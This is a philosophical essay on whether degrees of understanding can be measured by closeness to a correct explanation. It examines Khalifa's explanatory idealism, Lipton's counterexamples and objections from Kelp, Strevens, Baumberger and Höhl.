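# Can degrees of understanding be measured by how close an account comes to a correct explanation?

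## What does it mean to understand something better or worse?

Philosophers usually distinguish understanding from merely possessing facts. A student can memorise many facts from a textbook and still understand very little, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out. Understanding also comes in degrees. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), Kareem Khalifa gives the example of Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, and Bill, her freshman student. Both understand why the sky is blue, but Susan understands it better because she grasps many of the causes, their connections with deep theoretical principles, and the experiments and methods behind them, while Bill grasps only a tiny fraction of this.

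It is harder to say how much better one person understands something than another, and by what standard. One family of accounts measures a person's understanding by how close it comes to that of an ideal knower, such as someone who knows a correct and good explanation of why the sky is blue.

Philosophers came to these questions late. Carl Hempel, who did much to make explanation a respectable topic in the philosophy of science, distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can also make people feel that they understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) dates the revival of interest among epistemologists to the end of the twentieth century. It credits Henk de Regt with distinguishing the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, since someone can have either without the other. Even then, most of the debate treated understanding as all-or-nothing.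 Philosophers asked whether it requires an explanation, whether it must consist mostly of truths, and whether it is a kind of knowledge. Some of these disputes matter less if understanding comes in degrees, because meeting a condition that isn't required for understanding may still improve it.

### The basic terms

The *explanandum* is the fact to be explained, for instance that the sky is blue. Philosophers often write it as *p*. There is no explanation of why the sky is paisley, because *p* has to be true and the sky isn't paisley.

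A *potential explanation* is something that would explain p if it were true. A doctor who attributes a patient's fever to malaria has a potential explanation even if the patient has typhoid, because malaria would explain the fever. A *correct explanation* is a potential explanation that is at least approximately true. For example, the sky is blue because blue light has a short wavelength and air molecules scatter it in all directions. This explanation is correct but incomplete, since it omits the uneven mix of colours in sunlight, the absorption of violet in the high atmosphere, and the role of human eyes. Khalifa allows philosophers who doubt that science reaches the truth about unobservable things to replace approximate truth with a weaker standard.

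A *good explanation* has virtues such as simplicity, scope and precision, but it can have them and still be incorrect. The malaria diagnosis may trace every symptom to a single cause, fit all the evidence so far, and still be wrong. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* (2013), Khalifa discusses a doctor who makes this sort of mistake. He concludes that she misunderstands why the patient has the symptoms, however reasonable her diagnosis is. An explanation can also be correct without being very good. Oxygen helps to explain any fire, but it is very rarely the best explanation, partly because oxygen is present in so many places where nothing burns.

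A *what-if question* asks how p would have differed if something else had been different. For example, what colour would the sky have been if blue light had a longer wavelength? Many philosophers take the ability to answer such questions as a mark of understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Grimm holds that understanding a structure means being able to anticipate how a change in one part will or will not change the others. A good car mechanic can do this even for an engine she has never seen before.

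*Understanding-why* is understanding why a particular fact holds, such as why the sky is blue. *Objectual understanding* is understanding a whole subject matter, usually by means of a theory. Christoph Baumberger's *Explicating Objectual Understanding* (2019) illustrates the difference with climate science. One can understand why the global mean surface temperature has risen rapidly in recent decades, and one can understand climate change. The first is normally part of the second. The distinction matters because philosophers differ in which kind they discuss, and a standard that suits one may not suit the other. Khalifa writes about understanding-why, and thinks that it already captures whatever is philosophically important in objectual understanding. Baumberger writes about subject matters, as does Christoph Kelp in *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), whose "phenomena" range from the planet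 Earth to the rise of the Roman Empire.

Finally, *outright understanding* is what people attribute to someone when they say that the person understands, without a qualifier such as "better", "fairly well" or "to some degree", as in "Bill understands why the sky is blue." Whether such a sentence is true seems to depend on the context in which it is said. Khalifa, for example, knows that pressing the gas pedal makes his car move. This is enough for him to count as understanding why his car moves on the roads of Vermont, but not in a repair shop. He proposes that "S understands why p" is true in a context if S has at least minimal understanding and comes close enough, for that context, to *ideal understanding*, the highest degree that is logically possible, not just humanly possible. Kelp calls the highest degree maximal understanding.

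Daniel Wilkenfeld holds a similar view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a history student who counts as understanding in an introductory class but not in a room full of experts. J. Adam Carter, cited in the same entry, rejects this dependence on context. He argues that a more demanding setting is a reason to credit people with a lower degree of understanding, not to deny that they understand. But the student knows exactly as much in both rooms, as does Khalifa when he drives from the road into the shop. People just require more in the more demanding setting before they say that someone understands. An account of degrees can leave open how much they require, but explaining that requirement has to involve degrees, at least on Khalifa's and Kelp's view.

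### Three ways to account for degrees

Baumberger distinguishes three strategies in the literature. One, which Grimm adopts, is to define the least that counts as understanding and then say what improves on it. Grimm's minimum is a reliable grasp of what depends on what, which young children and higher animals can achieve. He then describes how this "animal" understanding can become "reflective".

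Others first define the highest degree of understanding, then treat lesser degrees as falling short of it. In 2013, Khalifa proposed a view of this kind called explanatory idealism, in which the ideal is knowledge of a correct and good explanation. Kelp's ideal is more demanding because it requires knowing everything there is to know about the phenomenon, in a suitably connected way.

One can also define degrees of understanding directly, without starting from either end of the scale. Wilkenfeld suggests that how well someone understands a phenomenon depends on how accurately she represents it and what good inferences she can make about it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Finnur Dellsén ties the degree to how accurately and comprehensively a person models the way the phenomenon depends on other things. Baumberger's own account also defines degrees directly.

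Baumberger raises a dilemma for accounts of degrees that start from a minimum. Understanding can vary along several dimensions, and the conditions that define the minimum either leave some of them out or include them all. If they leave some out, the minimum is a poor foundation for an account of degrees, and it becomes unclear why good understanding is not just understanding plus something else. Baumberger thinks Grimm runs this risk, because reflective understanding requires both a more reliable grasp of more dependencies and the ability to put them into words, and nothing in the animal minimum corresponds to that ability. If the conditions include every dimension and people must meet all of them in every context, the account will probably deny understanding to many who have some. If people can sometimes fall short on a few conditions and still count as understanding, the account no longer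 has a fixed minimum and has become a direct account of degrees.

Grimm's account leaves out some dimensions of understanding, but that may not be fatal to it. A knife is a tool that cuts. A good knife also has balance and keeps its edge, but nobody infers that it is a knife plus something else, because those qualities help it cut. Grimm could try to argue that putting dependencies into words likewise serves the purpose of understanding. He would then need to say what that purpose is, and that purpose would explain much of what the minimum was supposed to explain.

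Kelp calls the same approach "one of the fundamental errors in the literature". He thinks looking for a threshold first is why so many accounts of understanding set it too high, requiring an explanation or a full theory even though people can plainly understand something without one.

Khalifa's 2017 book does not fit neatly into any of the three groups. He now begins with a minimum and adds separate principles for when one person understands better than another. He derives the ideal from these principles, so that someone understands ideally when nobody could understand better. He describes the difference from Kelp's procedure as only methodological. This seems right as far as it goes, but while the comparative principles are enough to work out the ideal, starting from the ideal also requires a way to tell which of two people is nearer to it. Baumberger makes the related point that starting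 from a maximum does not force anyone to describe it in a way that helps with the degrees below. He suspects that Khalifa and Kelp mainly wanted to show that understanding is a matter of knowledge, rather than to give a theory of degrees.

### What a measure could be

Measuring understanding could mean at least three things, each requiring more than the last. A *partial order* ranks some pairs of people but can leave others unranked. A *full ranking* covers every pair, with ties allowed. A *scale* also gives the differences a size, so we can say that the gap between Susan and Bill is larger than the gap between Bill and his roommate.

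Khalifa describes how an attempt to compare two people's understanding can fail. One person may have an extremely accurate explanation but only a tenuous grasp of the evidence for it, while another has a less accurate explanation but a firm grasp of the evidence. Bill can serve as a milder example of the first, and a third person, Dana, as an example of the second. The marks out of ten are invented.

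| | Accuracy of the explanation | Grasp of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Susan | 9 | 9 |
| Bill | 7 | 2 |
| Dana | 4 | 6 |

The most cautious rule is that one person understands better than another if she does at least as well on both dimensions and better on at least one. By this rule, Susan understands better than both Bill and Dana, but Bill and Dana are unranked rather than tied. If they were tied, any small improvement would put Bill ahead, but raising his accuracy from 7 to 8 still leaves them unranked.

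To get a full ranking, someone has to decide how the dimensions trade off. If accuracy and evidence count equally, Dana has 10 points and Bill has 9. If accuracy counts double, Bill has 16 and Dana has 14. Susan stays on top under any positive weights, but the order of Dana and Bill depends entirely on the weights chosen. One can also rank everyone without adding up points, for example by ranking on accuracy first and using evidence only to break ties. This gives a complete order but doesn't show how much better one person's understanding is than another's.

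Adding marks together assumes that their sizes are meaningful, not just their order. Suppose another examiner ranks the three the same way on their grasp of the evidence, but gives Bill 5, Dana 7 and Susan 9. With equal weights, Bill now has 12 points and Dana 11, so they have changed places although the examiners agree about the order on both dimensions. Saying that "Susan understands it twice as well as Bill" would also require a point at which understanding is zero. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question where poor understanding ends and no understanding begins.

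Very little in the literature goes beyond a partial order. Khalifa's 2013 paper puts the word "measure" in quotation marks and compares sets. It counts one way of understanding p as inferior to another if everything it gives a person is a proper part of what the other gives. Two people who each know something the other does not are then incomparable, as Bill and Dana are. In 2017 he says that some comparisons will be messy, that the context may settle how much each dimension counts, and that he needs no quantitative metric, because most of his cases involve two people who share explanatory information, one of whom has something extra. Kelp makes degree of understanding a function of "distance" from the maximum, but he gives no rule for calculating that distance and remarks that nobody has come close to a detailed account of degrees.

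Baumberger doubts that a general rule for weighing the dimensions is possible. Someone who wants reliable projections of regional climate should prefer a model that resembles the real climate more closely, even if it is harder to grasp. In many classrooms, the model that is easier to grasp should be preferred, even if it resembles the climate less closely. A reviewer of his paper objected that, without weights, his account cannot rank a wide range of pairs in which each person is ahead on some dimension. He replied that we can rely on intuitive judgements about who understands better. To avoid arguing in a circle, we can use some of these judgements to set the weights in a given context and the rest to test the result, much as a modeller splits a dataset. The reply is reasonable, but it works only where people agree in their judgements about cases like Bill and Dana, and he offers no evidence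 on how often they do.

It still makes sense to talk of closeness. If Bill came to know everything that Dana knows and something more, he would be closer to Susan than Dana is, however closeness is measured. Whether closeness to a correct explanation can measure understanding therefore depends partly on whether anyone can define closeness for enough pairs of people, and precisely enough to be useful. It also depends on whether anyone could find out how close a given person has come. An examiner can tell from a few what-if questions that Susan is ahead of Bill, even without a definition of closeness. But the doctor who mistakes typhoid for malaria could have a perfect definition of distance from the correct diagnosis and still be unable to work out how far off she is, because she does not know the correct diagnosis.

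## What is the proposal to measure understanding against a known correct explanation?

The proposal began as a reply to the philosopher of science Peter Lipton. In *Understanding without Explanation*, an essay published posthumously in 2009, Lipton argued that people can understand why something happens without having an explanation of it. Khalifa accepted this, and proposed explanatory idealism to say why explanations still have a special place in understanding.

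Lipton distinguishes an explanation from the knowledge a person gains from it, and he identifies understanding with that knowledge. He lists four kinds, which he calls cognitive benefits: knowledge of causes, of necessity (that something had to be so), of possibility (how it could have come about, or failed to), and of unification (how it fits together with other phenomena). Anyone who gains one of these benefits in some other way has some understanding without an explanation, just as, in Khalifa's comparison, a person can get heat without burning lumber.

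Knowledge about p is part of understanding p only if an explanation of p could have provided it. Khalifa calls this Lipton's Assumption and states it more exactly: if knowing some fact b is part of understanding p, then there is a correct explanation of p such that anyone who knows that it explains p also knows b. For example, knowing who took the first colour photograph of a blue sky is not part of understanding why the sky is blue, because no explanation of the sky's colour would provide that knowledge.

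### Lipton's cases

Suppose Able is boxing Baker, a much better boxer who has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round. In the fifth, Able knocks Baker out with a lucky uppercut. A gambler who knows about the fix but missed the fight does not know what caused Able's win, but she knows that he would have won anyway if the fight had lasted until the tenth round. Lipton thinks this knowledge helps her understand why Able won.

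Lipton takes his example of necessity from Galileo. In Aristotle's physics, heavier bodies fall faster. Suppose someone ties a 5-kilogram ball to a 10-kilogram ball and drops them. The lighter ball should hold the heavier one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the 10-kilogram ball would alone. But the pair weighs 15 kilograms, so it should also fall faster. It cannot do both, so the acceleration of a falling body must be independent of its mass. According to Lipton, someone who follows this argument understands why acceleration must be independent of mass. He does not call the argument an explanation, because it shows that assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction but does not directly show why mass makes no difference.

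Lipton's discussion of unification draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Kuhn held that scientists learn much of what they know from exemplars, which are model problems with their solutions, such as the inclined plane or the conical pendulum. They come to see a new problem as similar to an old one and solve it in a similar way, often without being able to state the similarity. Lipton concludes that scientists know from analogy, not from explanation, how different phenomena fit together.

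The last examples concern causes. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the night sky, yet be unable to put it into words. A skilled operator of a complicated machine may also know what makes it behave as it does but be unable to tell anyone. Lipton requires an explanation to be explicit, so he concludes that "there is such a thing as tacit understanding, but not tacit explanation".

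Kelp finds these cases convincing, but other philosophers do not. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) argues that to understand why something is so is to grasp a correct explanation of it. He thinks that the gambler has the wrong explanation of Able's win and so only believes she understands it, and that the orrery user grasps an explanation she cannot articulate. Galileo's argument depends on the intuition that a rope is not the sort of thing that affects how bodies fall. If that intuition belongs to the correct explanation of why mass makes no difference, a person who follows the argument has grasped part of the explanation. Otherwise, she only has the impression of understanding.

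Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), rejects all four kinds of example, partly because she thinks Lipton's notion of explanation is too narrow. She counts anything that gives reasons for a phenomenon as an explanation, and Galileo's argument does give a reason, which is that it is logically impossible for one object to fall both faster and more slowly than the 10-kilogram ball.

This dispute makes only a limited difference to measuring understanding. If the gambler later finds out about the uppercut, Strevens and Khalifa would both say that she understands Able's win better than before. They disagree about whether she started with a little understanding or none.

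### Explanation as the ideal

Khalifa accepts all of Lipton's cases of understanding without an explanation, but asks why Lipton still uses explanations to settle what counts as understanding. He answers that knowledge of an explanation is the ideal. We measure how well someone understands p by how close she comes to having the benefits of knowing a correct and good explanation of it. Khalifa doesn't claim that people always assess understanding this way, since practical concerns can take priority over this ideal, as they can over political ideals.

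His reason is that whatever sets a standard also meets it. A morally ideal person is moral by definition, while anyone else who is moral is so only contingently. Khalifa finds the same asymmetry in understanding. Knowing a correct explanation of p always brings some understanding of why p, but the other routes can fail to bring any. For example, someone could argue that either the strong nuclear force conserves parity (roughly, it works the same way in a mirror) or unicorns exist, that unicorns do not exist, and that the strong force therefore conserves parity. The argument is sound, but nobody who follows it learns why parity is conserved. Similarly, "Four is to number as D is to letter" is a good analogy, but it does not explain why four is a number. Many people can also handle a bicycle without understanding the physics that keeps it upright.

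The asymmetry seems real, but it doesn't make explanation the ideal. An essay that passes meets the standard for passing by definition, but it may still fall short of the ideal. Even if explanations always give some understanding, we need a further argument to show that they give more than the alternatives do.

Khalifa provides one for what he calls the Superior Explanation Thesis. For every way of understanding p without an explanation, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation of p that gives all of the same understanding and more. If *U(w)* is the set of things that someone understands about p by a non-explanatory route *w*, and *U(e)* is the set that she would understand by knowing an explanation *e*, then

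for every *w* there is an *e* such that *U(w)* ⊊ *U(e)*,

where the symbol ⊊ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, and the second contains something else besides. A "reasonably good" explanation is one that a disinterested reader would find neither dreadful nor superhumanly demanding. The thesis goes beyond anything Lipton wrote. He could have held that the explanation sometimes only equals the other route, or that some phenomena have no explanation that anyone could know.

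The argument has the same four steps in each case:

1. Someone who understands p by a non-explanatory route lacks some cognitive benefit, *b\**.
2. There is a correct and reasonably good explanation of p that gives *b\** together with everything the route gives.
3. By Lipton's Assumption, *b\** is part of understanding p.
4. So someone who knows the explanation understands p better.

Khalifa thinks the cases make the thesis plausible but do not prove it conclusively. He thinks they leave the burden of proof with anyone who wants to draw a stronger conclusion from examples like Lipton's.

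Khalifa's argument, as worded, has a gap. Lipton's Assumption is that any part of understanding p is something an explanation could give. To show that *b\** is part of understanding p, Khalifa needs the converse, that what an explanation gives is part of understanding p. The gap is harmless when *b\** is knowledge of a cause, because Lipton himself put causes on his list, but it matters once Khalifa adds benefits of his own.

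### The boxing match

In the boxing match, p is the fact that Able won. The gambler knows that Able would have won in the tenth round anyway, but she does not know that the uppercut caused his win, and that knowledge is the missing benefit. A reporter who watched the fight and also uncovered the fix can explain that Able won because he knocked Baker out in the fifth, and that if he hadn't, Baker would have lost on purpose in the tenth. Because knowing the cause is part of understanding the win, the reporter understands everything that the gambler does and more.

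This works only if the reporter's knowledge of the fix comes with her explanation and isn't something she knows separately. Khalifa relies on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation must answer what-if questions. If Charlie knows that a firm hired Jones and that Jones had a lot of experience in the industry, but has no idea whether the firm would have hired him without it, Khalifa doubts that Charlie can know that the firm hired Jones *because* of his experience. Knowing an explanation therefore involves knowing something about what would have happened otherwise. Not every explanation answers every what-if question, but the thesis requires only one that answers the gambler's.

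The shortest correct explanation of Able's win leaves out the fix. A spectator at ringside may know that Able won because of the uppercut and still wrongly think that Baker would have won without it. The gambler could correct him. A fuller explanation would have to mention the fix, even though it never came into play. Philosophers dispute whether such backup causes belong in an explanation. Strevens names Woodward among several who think they do, but does not quite agree with them.

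If backup causes don't belong in explanations, then no explanation of Able's win includes what the gambler knows. Given Lipton's Assumption, this would not be a counterexample to the Superior Explanation Thesis, though it looks like one. The assumption implies that knowledge no explanation could give is not understanding, so the gambler would have no understanding for the reporter to match.

### Galileo's argument

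Khalifa points out that Galileo is criticising a potential explanation, which is a point Lipton does not mention. If differences in mass explained differences in how bodies fall, the two balls would have to fall both faster and more slowly than the heavy one alone. That is impossible, so mass does not explain the differences. Khalifa calls this sort of knowledge *critical information*, which he defines as true beliefs that potential explanations are incorrect.

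He argues that nobody can know a correct explanation without some critical information. A doctor who names the right cause of a patient's symptoms but can't rule out other causes has only made a lucky guess. (Kelp denies this, since people can learn an explanation from a trustworthy source without being able to dismiss its rivals.) Similarly, someone who knows the correct explanation of how objects accelerate should be able to rule out the mass hypothesis.

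Galileo learns from his argument that mass does not explain how objects accelerate, but not what does. According to Khalifa, the correct explanation is that an object's acceleration results from the net forces acting on it. Someone who knows this knows the cause and also has Galileo's critical information. Knowing the cause is part of understanding how objects accelerate, so she understands it better than he does.

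This version has two problems, one of which is easy to fix. Lipton's explanandum was that gravitational acceleration is independent of mass, while Khalifa's steps concern how objects accelerate. The comparison requires the same explanandum on both sides, and net forces alone do not explain why mass makes no difference. If you push two objects with equal force, the heavier one accelerates less. A better explanation is that gravity pulls twice as hard on a 10-kilogram ball as on a 5-kilogram ball, but the 10-kilogram ball also needs twice the force to reach the same acceleration. The force on a ball of mass *m* is *mg*, where *g* has the same value for every ball in the same place. Acceleration is force divided by mass, or *mg/m* = *g*, so the mass drops out. Anyone who follows this can see, whether or not she has heard of Aristotle, that differences in mass do not explain differences in fall.

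The other problem is harder. Lipton used the case as an example of knowledge of necessity, but the calculation does not show that acceleration *must* be independent of mass. It assumes that the *m* that determines how strongly gravity pulls on a ball is the same as the *m* that determines how hard the ball is to accelerate. As Strevens notes, the full explanation depends on this equivalence, which general relativity accounts for. But one can suppose without contradiction that the two differ.

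Khalifa expects the complaint that he has replaced necessity with critical information. He replies that the criticism is more fundamental to Galileo's understanding than the necessity is. Galileo would still have had an especially strong criticism of the mass hypothesis if he had shown only that it was implausible, and some philosophers think that this is all he showed. They may be right, but to support the thesis, the explanation has to give everything that Galileo's argument gives. If Galileo did prove an impossibility, he and a person with only the calculation each know something the other doesn't, so neither has the better understanding. Khalifa could add Galileo's argument to the explanation, or side with the philosophers who deny that it proves an impossibility. But he begins by granting Lipton that Galileo knows his conclusion to be necessarily true, and unless he withdraws that, the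 case supports the thesis less well than the boxing match does.

### Exemplars and tacit knowledge

In Lipton's other cases, people know what an explanation would tell them but cannot state it. Khalifa answers each case with a dilemma.

To deal with exemplars, he borrows Philip Kitcher's account of unification, on which an explanation unifies phenomena by showing that they all fit one general pattern, or schema. For example, many diseases fit the schema that a cell becomes defective because external agents, such as bacteria or viruses, invade it by certain pathways and disrupt it. Suppose a scientist can tell that two problems are alike. If her feel for the likeness already contains a schema, she tacitly knows an explanatory schema, and this is not a case of understanding without explanation. If it does not, someone who knows the schema understands more than she does, because that person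 also knows why the two problems have similar solutions.

Höhl supports the idea that explanations were involved all along. In Kuhn's account, exemplars work only together with other things that a scientific community shares, including commitments that help determine what it accepts as an explanation. But she also grants that spotting new cases is a skill, and that knowing a theory or an explanation does not guarantee it. This is a problem for Khalifa, because a student may recite the schema but fail to notice that a new problem fits it, when an experienced scientist would see this at once. The student knows the general pattern and the scientist knows that these two problems belong together, so neither knows everything that the other does. Khalifa can reply that the thesis only requires there to be *some* explanation that covers both, such as the schema along with a list of the problems it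 fits. That would include what the scientist knows about these problems, but not her ability to recognise the next one.

To address tacit knowledge, Khalifa imagines Dan, who knows that flipping a switch makes an object oscillate but has no words for the switch or the oscillation. Emily has the same knowledge of the cause and can also state it in English. If an explanation has to be in words, Emily has *semantic knowledge* that Dan lacks, which is the knowledge that certain words refer to certain causes. By the four-step argument, she understands better. If an explanation does not have to be in words, Dan may have one too. Khalifa adds Fred, who is mute and clearly gives an explanation when he expresses the same fact in sign language. If Dan flips the switch to show an audience how the object works, it is hard to say why his demonstration should be different in kind from Fred's signing.

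The view that explanations do not need words is the more convincing side of the dilemma. Strevens also holds that someone who grasps an explanation but cannot communicate it is just "the wrong person for the job" at present. If explanations do not need words, Dan and Emily know the same explanation, and nothing in the example makes her understanding better than his. The example is then not a case of understanding without explanation, so it does not bear on the Superior Explanation Thesis.

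The claim that semantic knowledge improves understanding is weaker. Khalifa argues that scientists have often needed a physical interpretation of their technical language before they could advance, and that students are often unconvincing when they complain that their written work doesn't reflect how well they understand. But the students are unconvincing because we suspect that someone who cannot write down the answer doesn't know it. We have no such suspicion about Dan, because the example stipulates that he knows the cause. If Emily learns to describe the switch in Portuguese, she knows that more words refer to the same causes. If semantic knowledge is part of understanding why the object oscillates, then learning Portuguese has improved her understanding of why it oscillates, which is hard to believe. Khalifa could say that one language is enough, but then he would have to explain what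 the first language contributes that the second does not.

Höhl describes a similar pair, Amy and Bob, who can get an equally clear signal from the same laser system. Amy can explain that the mirrors have to be in a certain position to keep the light beams in phase, so that they amplify the signal. Bob can say only that he tried many other positions and they worked less well. Höhl credits Amy with the more sophisticated understanding. This is surely right, but Bob doesn't know about the phases, so he lacks more than the ability to explain. If someone replaced the laser with one of a different wavelength, Amy would know what the new position had to achieve, while Bob would have to start trying positions again. The case supports the view that knowing more about causes improves understanding, but it does not show that being able to state them does.

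### Does explanation win by definition?

Khalifa adds three benefits to Lipton's list: critical information, knowledge of inferential structure (such as schemas) and semantic knowledge. He introduces each one when he needs it to answer one of Lipton's examples, and he gives no general rule for what can be added. Without such a rule, one could always find something that explainers know and others do not, and call it a benefit.

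Khalifa could have used a rule based on what-if questions, under which knowledge counts as part of understanding p if it helps a person answer such questions about p. Critical information passes this test in Galileo's case, because someone who knows that mass does not explain how bodies fall knows that a ball with twice the mass would have fallen just as fast. Schemas also pass, since someone who knows how infections damage cells can say what would have happened if the bacteria had been unable to get in. Semantic knowledge fails, because Emily's words don't help her answer any question about the oscillating object that Dan could not answer by pointing. The rule would keep most of what Khalifa adds and drop semantic knowledge, the benefit that is hardest to defend.

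It would also remove what Khalifa calls a "straightforward recipe". To show that an explanation gives more understanding than tacit knowledge does, he imagines a tacit knower who can also say what she knows. This recipe can never fail, so it proves too little. One could also use it to show that owning an orrery is the ideal of understanding. If someone who can explain in words why planets seem to move backwards also had an orrery and knew what each of its parts stands for, she would know everything she knew before and something more.

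Khalifa would answer that people can't learn from any explanation what the parts of an orrery stand for, so by Lipton's Assumption this knowledge isn't part of understanding the motion of the planets. But then explanation ranks above the orrery because of the assumption itself. If only knowledge that an explanation could give counts as understanding, then any understanding gained another way could also have come from an explanation.

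However, the thesis is not completely trivial. Lipton's Assumption guarantees that some explanation gives each benefit, while Khalifa claims that a single explanation gives all of a route's benefits and at least one more. One can often get all the route's benefits by joining several explanations into one, provided that the result does not demand superhuman abilities. The gambler and Galileo also lack a further benefit, because neither can say what caused the thing they are trying to understand. The thesis has content and is probably true in cases like theirs, but in cases like Dan's, where the person already knows the cause, it is true only if putting the cause into words counts as a further benefit.

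This is enough to answer Lipton, who accepted the assumption. It would not persuade someone who thinks an orrery can give people a kind of understanding that no explanation could, because that person rejects the assumption and Khalifa does not offer an independent argument for it.

### Comparing people who fall short

The four-step argument compares sets of benefits, so it gives only a partial order, even though explanatory idealism is a claim about how well people approximate an ideal, which suggests a distance. Adding a doctor to the boxing match makes it clearer how much the partial order leaves unranked. She missed the fight and knows nothing about the fix, but her tests have ruled out that anyone drugged Baker.

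| | Knows that the uppercut caused the win | Knows that Able would have won anyway | Knows that nobody drugged Baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | yes | yes | yes |
| Spectator | yes | no | no |
| Gambler | no | yes | no |
| Doctor | no | no | yes |

The reporter understands Able's win better than any of the others. The gambler and the doctor, neither of whom has an explanation, are incomparable. So are the spectator and the gambler, even though the spectator knows a correct explanation of the win and the gambler does not. The Superior Explanation Thesis implies only that for each person without an explanation, there is some explanation that would give anyone who knew it a better understanding than that person has. It does not imply that everyone who knows an explanation understands better than everyone who lacks one.

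If we compare the gambler and the doctor by how far each falls short of what the reporter knows, the result depends on how we count benefits. Each falls short by two, so they seem equally close. But if we divide the doctor's knowledge into the fact that nobody gave Baker a sedative and the fact that nobody gave him alcohol, the doctor has two benefits to the gambler's one, although she knows no more than before. Many people would also say that the spectator is closer to the reporter than the doctor is, because the actual cause matters more than the absence of drugs. Khalifa seems to share this intuition, since he contrasts the direct understanding that comes from knowing the cause with the "oblique" kind that the gambler and Galileo have. Comparing sets of benefits does not capture this intuition, because every benefit in a set counts equally.

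Longer lists of benefits make this worse. With three benefits there are eight possible combinations, and inclusion ranks 19 of the 28 pairs. With ten benefits, it ranks only about 11 per cent of the pairs. These figures assume that every combination can occur. The real proportion should be higher, because some benefits come together. For example, a person who knows the cause of something usually also knows a little about what would have happened without it. But adding a benefit can never rank two people who were incomparable before. It can only separate people who were tied or undo an existing ranking.

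## Is knowing the best explanation the highest degree of understanding?

Khalifa's ideal is knowledge of a correct and good explanation, but it is not obvious where this ideal lies on the scale. Kelp considers whether knowing such an explanation is the highest degree of understanding, the degree at which people count as understanding outright, or the lowest degree above zero.

Kelp concludes that Khalifa's standard must be the standard for the highest degree of understanding, because Khalifa accepts Lipton's cases and no lower degree fits them. Someone who follows Galileo's thought experiment has no explanation, yet in the context of Lipton's discussion it is true to say that she understands why acceleration is independent of mass. So people can count as understanding something outright without an explanation. They can also have some understanding without one, since nobody counts as understanding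 something she doesn't understand at all.

Khalifa's wording allows a weaker reading, which Kelp does not discuss. When Khalifa introduces explanatory idealism, he says that *other* ways of understanding should be assessed by how well they replicate what an explanation provides. Similarly, a critic may judge recordings by how close they come to a live concert without thinking that every live concert is perfect. On this reading, someone who knows an explanation could still understand better, and Kelp's objections would not affect Khalifa's view. But the standard would then not apply to Susan and Bill, who both have explanations of why the sky is blue. The ideal can measure the whole range of understanding only if it is the highest degree of understanding.

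### The student who memorised the answer

Suppose a student has memorised that gravitational acceleration depends on the net forces acting on an object and not on its mass, and that this is a correct and good explanation of why acceleration is independent of mass. Several philosophers argue that the student knows the explanation but doesn't understand. Khalifa replies that she does understand to some degree, and would understand better if she learned further causal or theoretical details, or more and better explanations.

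Kelp finds this reply plausible but points out that it conflicts with the ideal. If knowing a correct and good explanation is the highest degree of understanding, the student has already reached it and cannot understand any better.

He suggests a repair on Khalifa's behalf, which is to raise the ideal to knowledge of the *best and most complete* correct explanation. The student then has some understanding but falls short of the ideal. Khalifa already leans this way, since he says that better explanations answer more what-if questions, and so explanations that function as ideals answer more of them. However, the repair makes the ideal much harder to reach, because complete explanations are not readily available. Khalifa had called his ideal less utopian than the ideal society on the grounds that many correct explanations are readily available.

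The repair also works only if the student's problem is a lack of information. If her problem is that she learned by rote, she could memorise the complete explanation too and be no better off. Kelp deals with this separately, by requiring that a person's knowledge be well connected. His main objection to the repaired ideal would apply even to a student who had learned the explanation properly.

### The rival explanation

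Suppose *e1* is the best and most complete correct explanation of p, and *e2* is an equally complete but incorrect rival.

- At t1, a trustworthy teacher tells a student that *e1* explains p, and she comes to know it.
- At t2, she hears about *e2*, which seems equally plausible. She has no way to dismiss it, because nothing about *e1* marks it as the better explanation.
- At t3, she learns of a proof that *e2* is impossible, much as Galileo's argument is supposed to show that mass cannot explain how bodies fall.

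Kelp thinks it highly plausible that she understands p better at t3 than at t1. But she knows the same explanation, *e1*, at both times, because *e1* was already complete and the proof about *e2* is not part of it.

His argument shows that the following four premises cannot all be true:

1. Anyone who knows the best and most complete explanation of p understands p to the highest degree.
2. At t1, the student knows the best and most complete explanation of p.
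3. At t3, she understands p better than she did at t1.
4. Nobody can understand p better than someone who understands it to the highest degree.

By premises 1 and 2, the student understands p to the highest degree at t1. By premise 4, she cannot improve after that, but by premise 3, she does. Premise 4 is true by definition, so one of the others must be false. Kelp rejects premise 1, the repaired ideal. Anyone who wants to keep it must deny either that the student knew the explanation at t1 or that she understood p better at t3.

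Khalifa can't easily deny that she improved, because he counts critical information, such as Galileo's discovery about mass, as part of understanding. He therefore has to reject premise 2, which he can do by appealing to his claim that knowing an explanation requires ruling out its rivals. If that claim is right, the student did not know *e1* at t1.

### Knowing an explanation from someone else

Khalifa thinks that someone who can't rule out rival explanations has only made a lucky guess. Kelp replies that people often learn explanations from others. If a second, equally trustworthy source later offers the student a rival explanation, she can't dismiss it just because she believes *e1*. But she may still have known *e1* before she heard of the rival.

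Kelp compares this to a paradox from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If a claim is true, any evidence against it is misleading. It seems to follow that someone who knows the claim can decide in advance to ignore all future evidence against it, which would be dogmatic. The usual answer is that new evidence may take away a person's knowledge even if the evidence is misleading. In the same way, the student may know *e1* at t1, lose that knowledge at t2 and recover it at t3.

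Kelp has the stronger argument here. Suppose a doctor runs tests, rules out malaria, and correctly tells a patient that typhoid is causing her fever. The patient could not have ruled out malaria herself, but she isn't guessing. Someone had to rule it out for the diagnosis to be more than luck, and the doctor did. If patients and students had to repeat this work before they knew an explanation, they would know very few of the explanations they have learned.

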